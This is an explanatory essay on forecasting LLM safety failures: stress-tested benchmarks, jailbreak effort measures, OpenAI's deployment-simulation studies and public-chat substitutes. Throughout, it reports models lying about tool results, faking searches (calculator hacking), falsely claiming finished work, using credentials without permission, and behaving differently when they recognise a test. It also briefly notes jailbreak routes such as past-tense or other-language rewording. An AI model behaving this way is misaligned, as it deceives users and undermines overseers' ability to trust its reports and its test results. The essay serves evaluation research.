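Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, goes directly from test prompts to expected failures in deployment. The method borrows from electronics, where engineers stress components to make them fail sooner. Broadwater took 90 prompts from a safety benchmark, five for each of 18 kinds of risk such as fraud and weapons, and ran each prompt 100 times on each model at a temperature of 0. Another model judged the responses. Broadwater then multiplied the average failure rate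 by the number of queries:

expected failures = number of queries × failure rate per response

For 100,000 queries, this gives about 19,504 failures for Google's Gemma 3N E4B and 7,821 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, both small open models. The comparison depends heavily on the definition of a failure:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
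| Also responses with no explicit refusal | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| Also gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

These are forecasts for deployment only if all 100,000 queries come from the same mixture as the 90 prompts, which would mean that users constantly ask about fraud, weapons and similar subjects. If only 0.1% of queries resembled these prompts and the models never failed on the rest, the widest definition would give about 20 failures for Gemma and eight for GPT-OSS. About 6% of GPT-OSS's responses to the test prompts were gibberish, while Gemma produced none. If GPT-OSS also produced gibberish for 0.02% of ordinary queries, the order of the models would reverse, with about 28 failures for GPT-OSS and still 20 for Gemma.

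Broadwater says that the estimates are conditional on the operational profile used in the test and that the formula is a first approximation. But the test profile has an equal number of prompts from each risk category, and the paper offers no evidence that any group of users sends prompts in those proportions.

Broadwater also argues that ordinary benchmark scores hide these failures because they rely on too few responses. With three responses per prompt, Gemma scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS 0.989. The paper's scoring rule gives one point for a safe response, half a point for a missing refusal and nothing for the other failures. Under that rule, Gemma scores 0.876 and GPT-OSS 0.924 on the 9,000 responses from each model. Collecting more responses makes an average more precise and reveals which prompts fail only occasionally, but it doesn't systematically lower the average. Chance can hardly explain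 gaps this large between tests that used the same prompts and temperature, so the judging or something else in the set-up probably differed.

### Attackers choose inputs because they fail

Defenders of red teaming can object that a sample of ordinary use leaves out the users who matter most, the attackers, who choose inputs because those inputs make the model fail. Last month's logs may not contain a particular jailbreak, but once someone posts it on a forum, thousands of people may send it. When the developer blocks it, they will look for another. No fixed profile can describe these users, because the profile changes as they react to the model's failures. Bishop and Povyakalo's bound for a mistaken profile is little help here because it requires a complete list of the kinds of input.

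Bev Littlewood worked on this problem before co-writing the 1997 paper on operational testing. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) count attackers, along with normal users, as part of a system's operating environment. They point out that attackers learn about a system, abandon methods that stop working and invent attacks nobody had imagined. They conclude that security never has the fixed operational profile that reliability theory assumes.

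They propose measuring security by the effort an attacker has to spend. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the counterpart of reliability is

R(e) = the probability that E is greater than e

Effort can include money, time and skill, and can even be the size of a bribe. An owner who wants to know the chance of a breach in the next year also needs to know how much effort attackers will spend in that time. Littlewood and colleagues leave this question aside because the answer varies so much between applications. In *Towards operational measures of computer security*, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995) described two experiments on how to measure effort and reward.

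Some AI evaluators now report how much effort an attack takes. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for *universal* jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request. It has found one for every system it has tested, so a yes-or-no result does little to distinguish these systems. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological misuse on one system. On another, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack. AISI also found that protection varied widely between kinds of request, with biological misuse among the best defended.

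FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures the effort of an attack in dollars. Its researchers built a tool that combines known jailbreak techniques, then calculated how much an attacker would have to spend on it to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) puts the cost at $58 for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every area, and $24 for one limited to hacking. The researchers found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using their tool would probably have to spend more than $14,000. The paper makes clear that this is a lower bound for a particular attacker, not a certificate of safety. For some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many jailbreaks.

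A lower bound on the effort needed for a breach summarizes a clean red-team result better than an attack success rate of 0%, because it includes how much effort the red team spent. But one campaign is only one measurement. If the effort needed for a breach followed an exponential distribution, the simplest assumption, a single success after seven hours would be compatible with an average of about two to 280 hours. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that this distribution fits. The chance of success in each further hour falls when attackers try their best ideas first and rises when they learn from their failures.

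They also ask whether many small attacks are equivalent to one large attack, but don't know the answer. Seven hours of an expert's time may be very different from one minute from each of 420 amateurs. The measured effort also covers only the first breach. Some weaknesses then allow many more breaches with hardly any extra effort, and anyone can copy a published jailbreak for free.

The objection is right that operational testing can't measure security against attackers who adapt. But an attack success rate isn't a substitute, because the attacks a red team chooses are no more representative of future attacks than last month's logs are. Developers can more defensibly report both an estimate of θ for ordinary use and a measure of how much effort attackers need to succeed.

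### Random outputs, retraining and unequal harm

Unlike the Zune routine, which hangs on the same dates every time, a language model may refuse a request 49 times and answer it on the fiftieth. The definition of θ can accommodate this. If f(t) is the chance that the model fails on prompt t, then

θ = the sum of Q(t) × f(t) over all prompts t

Operational testing still estimates this correctly with one response per sampled prompt, but confirming a repair becomes harder. If a jailbreak worked once in 50 attempts before the repair, a single refusal afterwards is almost no evidence that the repair worked. The developers would need 149 refusals in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that the jailbreak now works less than 2% of the time.

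Repairs to models also fit the theory badly, because the theory assumes that a repair adds no new failing inputs. A programmer can often make a small correction without adding any. Retraining adjusts parameters that contribute to many responses, so developers can't assume that the model's other behaviour stays the same. A model that has learned to refuse more harmful requests may start refusing harmless ones. XSTest, one of the benchmarks that Kaur reviews, contains 250 safe prompts to check for this. A separate filter is closer to an ordinary repair because it leaves the model unchanged, but it can also block harmless conversations.

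Retraining can also be too narrow. Kaur distinguishes between a model that has learned to refuse a particular wording and one that avoids the harm in any wording. Attackers have got around refusals by putting a request in the past tense or in another language. Nobody can say exactly which failing inputs retraining removed, so formulas that add up separate failure regions are rougher approximations for AI models than for conventional software. A retrained model needs new tests for the old weakness, for harmless requests and for abilities unrelated to the repair.

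Failures also vary more in severity than in most software. An attack success rate counts tips for using dating apps and instructions for a weapon as one success each. Weighting each failure by the harm it does would help in principle, but a judge that only checks for a refusal doesn't record how harmful the answer was. AISI cautions that even a model that complies may give inaccurate answers, or answers that a novice can't use. For the worst kinds of misuse, a single successful attack could matter more than any number of minor failures, so a low average rate gives little assurance of safety.

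### What a found failure establishes

Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red teaming is often meant as an "existence proof" with no measurement. For that purpose it doesn't need an operational profile. Suppose a red team gets a harmful response it can reproduce. If its procedure would wrongly report such a response only 1% of the time, then by Kaur's formula the finding multiplies the odds that the model can produce it by up to 100. A clean benchmark result hardly changes those odds when the response is rare.

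The red team also knows a way to reach the failure and roughly how much effort it took. Developers can study the failing conversation, look for related ones, and change the model or its filters. But the successful attack doesn't show how often ordinary users will encounter the failure, or how many similar weaknesses remain. As in the debugger's nightmare, a long list of repairs may still leave the largest source of failures unfixed.

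A fix also has to be tested. The Decoder reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version kept AISI from checking how well the final ones worked. The jailbreak proved that the earlier safeguards had a serious weakness and gave OpenAI something specific to fix, but it didn't show whether the fix worked.

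## Forecasts from test prompts compared with deployed language models

After releasing a model, a developer can count its failures in real use and see which tests predicted them. OpenAI published such a comparison in June 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often several ChatGPT models would misbehave, using a form of operational testing and, for comparison, prompts on which earlier models had failed. They then checked both sets of forecasts against real conversations.

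### Replaying real conversations

Their method, deployment simulation, borrows its operational profile from the previous model's users:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message (the *prefix*) and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply to each prefix.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
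4. Graders, which are language models with fixed instructions, mark the failures in each category. The share of replies they mark is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders mark real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

As with any operational test, the forecast is unbiased only if the new model's users have the same kinds of conversation as those replayed and the replay works like the real service.

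The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. It leaves out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who hadn't let OpenAI use their data to improve models. Of the 20 categories, 11 concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine concern behaviour such as misrepresenting what a tool returned. All were rare, with GPT-5.4's rates ranging from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies.

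The same graders mark the replays and the real conversations, so the comparison shows how well the method predicts the failure rates the graders report, which may differ from the true rates. If a grader wrongly flagged five harmless replies in every 100,000 as failures, these false alarms would appear in both the forecast and the outcome, and a category with almost no real failures would look well predicted.

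### Which way the rates moved

The competing forecasts came from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which are real user prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI reports the results in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. In the GPT-5.4 card, it warns that error rates on these prompts don't represent average traffic. The prompts cover nine of the 20 categories, so three releases allowed 27 predictions of whether a category would become more or less common.

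In 13 of these cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, including all seven that the Challenging Prompts predicted correctly. Three of the other five concern extremism, where every model's failure rate on the prompts was 0.0%, so the prompts predicted no change. A debug test that has stopped producing failures can't show whether models are getting better or worse. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7.

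In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the prompts nine times, which is close to chance. Developers don't know before a release which changes will be large, so the overall record of 20 of 27 against 16 of 27 better indicates what to expect, although getting a small change wrong does less harm.

### From prompt scores to rates

The Challenging Prompts don't directly predict a rate in use, so Williams and colleagues had to convert the scores. For each category, they took the three earlier models and fitted a line between the logarithm of a model's failure rate on the prompts, x, and the logarithm of its failure rate in use, q:

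log q = α log x + β

They then read off the value for GPT-5.4. With only three points per line, the results can be strange. These are the figures for disallowed sexual content:

| Model | Failure rate on the prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.9% | 88.7 |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.6% | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7% | 110.2 |

Among the first three models, those that did worse on the prompts did better in use. The line therefore slopes downward and predicts 53.9 for GPT-5.4, about half the true rate. The line for violent wrongdoing also slopes downward. In both of these real cases, the detection rate is a poor guide to θ.

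This table compares the forecasts for GPT-5.4 in nine of the 20 categories, again per 100,000 replies:

| Category | Real rate | Simulation | Challenging Prompts | GPT-5.2's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
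| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | – | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | – | 65.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | – | 11.0 |

The simulation gave the better forecast in six of the nine categories that the prompts cover. If the two methods were equally accurate, a lead at least this large would arise by chance about 4.7% of the time. Williams and colleagues don't treat the result as confirmatory, because they corrected an error in the prompt-based forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

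The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. Those forecasts beat the test prompts in seven of nine categories (p = 0.13). In April, after the release but before looking at the outcomes, they registered new forecasts from an improved simulation, which beat the prompts in eight of nine (p = 0.006). The later correction made the prompts a stronger baseline and reduced the simulation's wins to six of nine. The evidence favors the simulation, but the forecasts registered before the release did not establish a clear lead.

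### No gain over last model's rates

The simplest forecast is that the new model will fail as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this forecast in 11 of 20 categories but did slightly worse on average. The score measures how improbable the observed number of failures was under each forecast, so errors in common categories count heavily. Without the category for fabricated facts, the simulation would have done better on average. OpenAI has since said that its grader for fabricated facts is less precise than others, so the average is a weak reason to prefer either method.

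Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of forecast and real rates, over 60 forecasts for three models. But almost any sensible forecast would correlate well, because some categories are always about 100 times as common as others. For GPT-5.4, their figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates unchanged. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

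The researchers emphasize the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was closer than a forecast of no change in 8 of those 11 categories, but in only 3 of the other 9. This division favors the simulation in the first group and hurts it in the second, because a forecast of no change is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less in the second. But a forecast of no change can never warn developers that a rate will rise. The rate of lying about tools more than tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly, so a developer could have acted on the prediction before release.

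Press coverage made the method sound more reliable than it was. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the simulation correctly predicted the direction of large changes 92% of the time (12 of 13 cases). It omits the simulation's worst error and the fact that, overall, the simulation did no better than the previous model's rates.

### A 21-fold error

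That error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the forecast was for a large fall, but the rate tripled.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations. If that replay gives the wrong rate, the cause must be a difference between the replay and the real service, not a change in what users ask. They measured the effect of the users separately by comparing GPT-5.4's replies to prefixes from its own users with its replies to prefixes from GPT-5.2's users.

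The largest errors came mostly from the replay. With a perfect replay, the biggest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and they say they have since fixed it.

The factor of 2.5 is also evidence of how much a wrong operational profile matters. In theory, a wrong profile can change a small θ enormously, but using the previous model's profile caused only a moderate error here. This may not hold after a bigger change. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive versions of the same product, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the forecasts would remain accurate if a model's capabilities suddenly expanded.

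Usage also drifts while a model is in service. In the median category, failure rates varied more during one model's time in service than between successive models, although in the categories with the most variation, they varied more between models. Changes in usage may not explain all of this variation, because OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods. The researchers drew conversation prefixes from a long period to average out seasonal changes, but they now think the most recent conversations might have worked better.

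### Failures too rare to replay

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the practical limit of the method at about one failure in 200,000 messages. A replay of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have ten such failures daily.

Williams and colleagues suggest using weighted samples to estimate such rare failures, but point out that even this would fail if the new model had abilities that no old conversation involved. OpenAI therefore recommends using deployment simulation alongside red teaming and other searches for rare failures.

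The automated audit also has limits. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers established only in hindsight that the audit would have found it before release. A similar audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour, and the researchers conclude that none occurred in more than about one reply in 35,000. A behaviour at that rate should appear about 20 times in the sample, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The conclusion assumes that the audit detects anything that appears ten times or more, but the only example supporting this is calculator hacking, which was relatively common.

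### When models recognise a test

Another advantage of real conversations is that they don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 from real use, simulated deployment and several conventional tests. They asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether each transcript came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test and for mentions of how someone might grade or monitor it.

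| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning considers grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

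The first column shows what the model can recognise when asked. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or instructions to write a file called solution.py, made this easy. The other two columns are more relevant to an estimate because they show what the model considered while doing the task. They vary greatly between tests. Most mentions in the scheming tests came from one set of tasks about sabotaging a safety evaluation, where the rate was 44%, while several other sets had none.

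A failure rate measured in testing applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both, so it matters whether the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model fails on 2% of the prompts it classifies as real use and 0.2% of those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 99% of test prompts and 95% of real ones, it will fail on about 0.22% of the test prompts and about 1.9% of the real ones, a rate nearly nine times as high.

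Tests can also overestimate harmful behavior in deployment. When Anthropic recreated the circumstances of some cybersecurity incidents in a simulation, two of its models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying these results to the real world.

Test recognition probably doesn't explain why deployment simulation did better than the Challenging Prompts, because those prompts also come from real users. OpenAI says many of its conventional tests avoid test recognition for this reason. The more likely explanation is that the developers selected the prompts because they had produced failures. A debug test can still be realistic. Igor Ivanov, who designs tests for scheming, reports making some that models couldn't distinguish from real conversations.

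### Replaying the work of coding agents

Coding agents are harder to replay because they run commands, change files and use other systems. An unreleased model can't safely do this on live systems, so OpenAI has another language model simulate what each tool would return. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI's staff. A judging model saw a real and a simulated transcript of the same task and had to pick the real one. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would pick the simulated one 50% of the time. At first, the judge picked it only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the simulator could use the original transcript, a copy of the code, records of earlier tool results and read-only access to network services.

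Later models have seemed to suspect tests more often. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the simulated transcript passed for the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original transcripts was 0.76%, but these came from a mixture of models, so differences between models may explain some of the gap.

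OpenAI used the replay to test whether Astra would misbehave less than Sol. Over 54,218 tasks, its monitor flagged severe actions, such as using a login credential without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. However, this check can't exclude tasks in which a model suspected a test but didn't mention it. The same system card reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did, so it may also reveal less about its suspicions.

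### Forecasts since the study

In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI began reporting its forecasts by comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, instead of with the old model's real failure rate. If simulation halves every failure rate, for example, the ratio between the two models is still correct. The method doesn't help if simulation distorts the two models' behaviour differently.

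The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 (0.07% of replies, up from 0.05%) and about 40% fewer harmful responses about mental health. OpenAI used a 10% significance level and didn't adjust for multiple comparisons, so some of the changes it counted as significant may be noise.

OpenAI also checked the simulation by replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI could not complete the last step of the method, comparing its GPT-5.5 forecasts with the real rates, because it had changed the simulation so much that the two were no longer comparable. It says it will prioritise this check. OpenAI did make a partial check for its coding agents. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more severe unwanted actions than GPT-5.5,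 and monitoring of real use at OpenAI found a similar increase.

One of Anthropic's system cards from April 2026 includes a related test, which replays transcripts from its coding tool, Claude Code, to check for destructive actions. Developers can compare two models using replays alone, but they can confirm the measured rates only by later counting destructive actions in real use.

### Public conversations as a substitute

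Only the developer can access its users' conversations, so outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's study. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat. Its million conversations come from people who used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share what they wrote. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations, had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply, and compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT.

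The old conversations predicted failure rates better than one might expect. On the three models also in the main study, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. Across all five models, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. This is accurate enough to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but not to estimate θ precisely.

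WildChat was less useful for comparing similar models. When Williams and colleagues used it to predict which of two GPT-5-series models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The forecasts were worst for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, including calculator hacking and falsely claiming to have finished work. This makes sense because people give agents long tasks and tools, while about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

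The size of this gap is uncertain. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large in the agentic categories as in the others, but an average error of only 3.6 over all eight categories of misaligned behaviour, six of which are agentic. The two figures can't come from the same measure if a perfect forecast has an error of 1. A separate statistical score, which allows for chance in small counts, also shows significantly larger errors for the agentic categories, so the finding that these errors are larger is more reliable than the factor of 37.

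Outsiders also can't usually see a model's reasoning, which helps graders decide whether the model was deceiving the user. Hiding the reasoning from the graders raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 3.6 to 4.0. The error rose most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

### Petri and ordinary chats

Sheahan and Carroll also report a result that favors debug testing. They gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They then compared the resulting ranking of the models with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations. Petri's users think of situations in which misbehaviour would be harmful and test models in them. For example, Anthropic's researchers write scenarios as simulated deployments and then read the transcripts.

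Eleven models were scored both on ordinary chats, many of them brief and trivial, and on scenarios designed to provoke deception and resistance to oversight. The two sets of scores ranked the models in almost the same order, agreeing on 53 of the 55 pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.973.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. The first is that a model has a general tendency to behave well or badly, which shows in ordinary chats and also governs what it does when the stakes are high. If so, developers could learn something from a sample of everyday use about dangerous failures that are too rare to appear in it. The second is that Petri's overall score depends mainly on common faults, such as inventing facts or agreeing to too much. Both methods would then measure general quality, and developers could learn little from either ranking about the rare failures that Petri's scenarios are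 meant to provoke. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. One way to find out would be to rank the models using only Petri's most serious findings and see whether the two rankings still agree.

Release dates may also explain part of the agreement. Both sets of scores show similar trends over time, and if newer models do better on most safety tests, almost any two tests will rank a mixture of old and new models in a similar order. Comparing models released at about the same time would be a harder test. The judge is an OpenAI model and may score other OpenAI models too highly, as Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge. When they used OpenAI's o3 as the judge instead, only five of 105 pairs of models changed order, but o3 may have the same bias.

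The agreement on how the models rank doesn't extend to their failure rates. A buyer may be able to use Petri's scores to choose between models, but can't use them to estimate how often the chosen model will fail.
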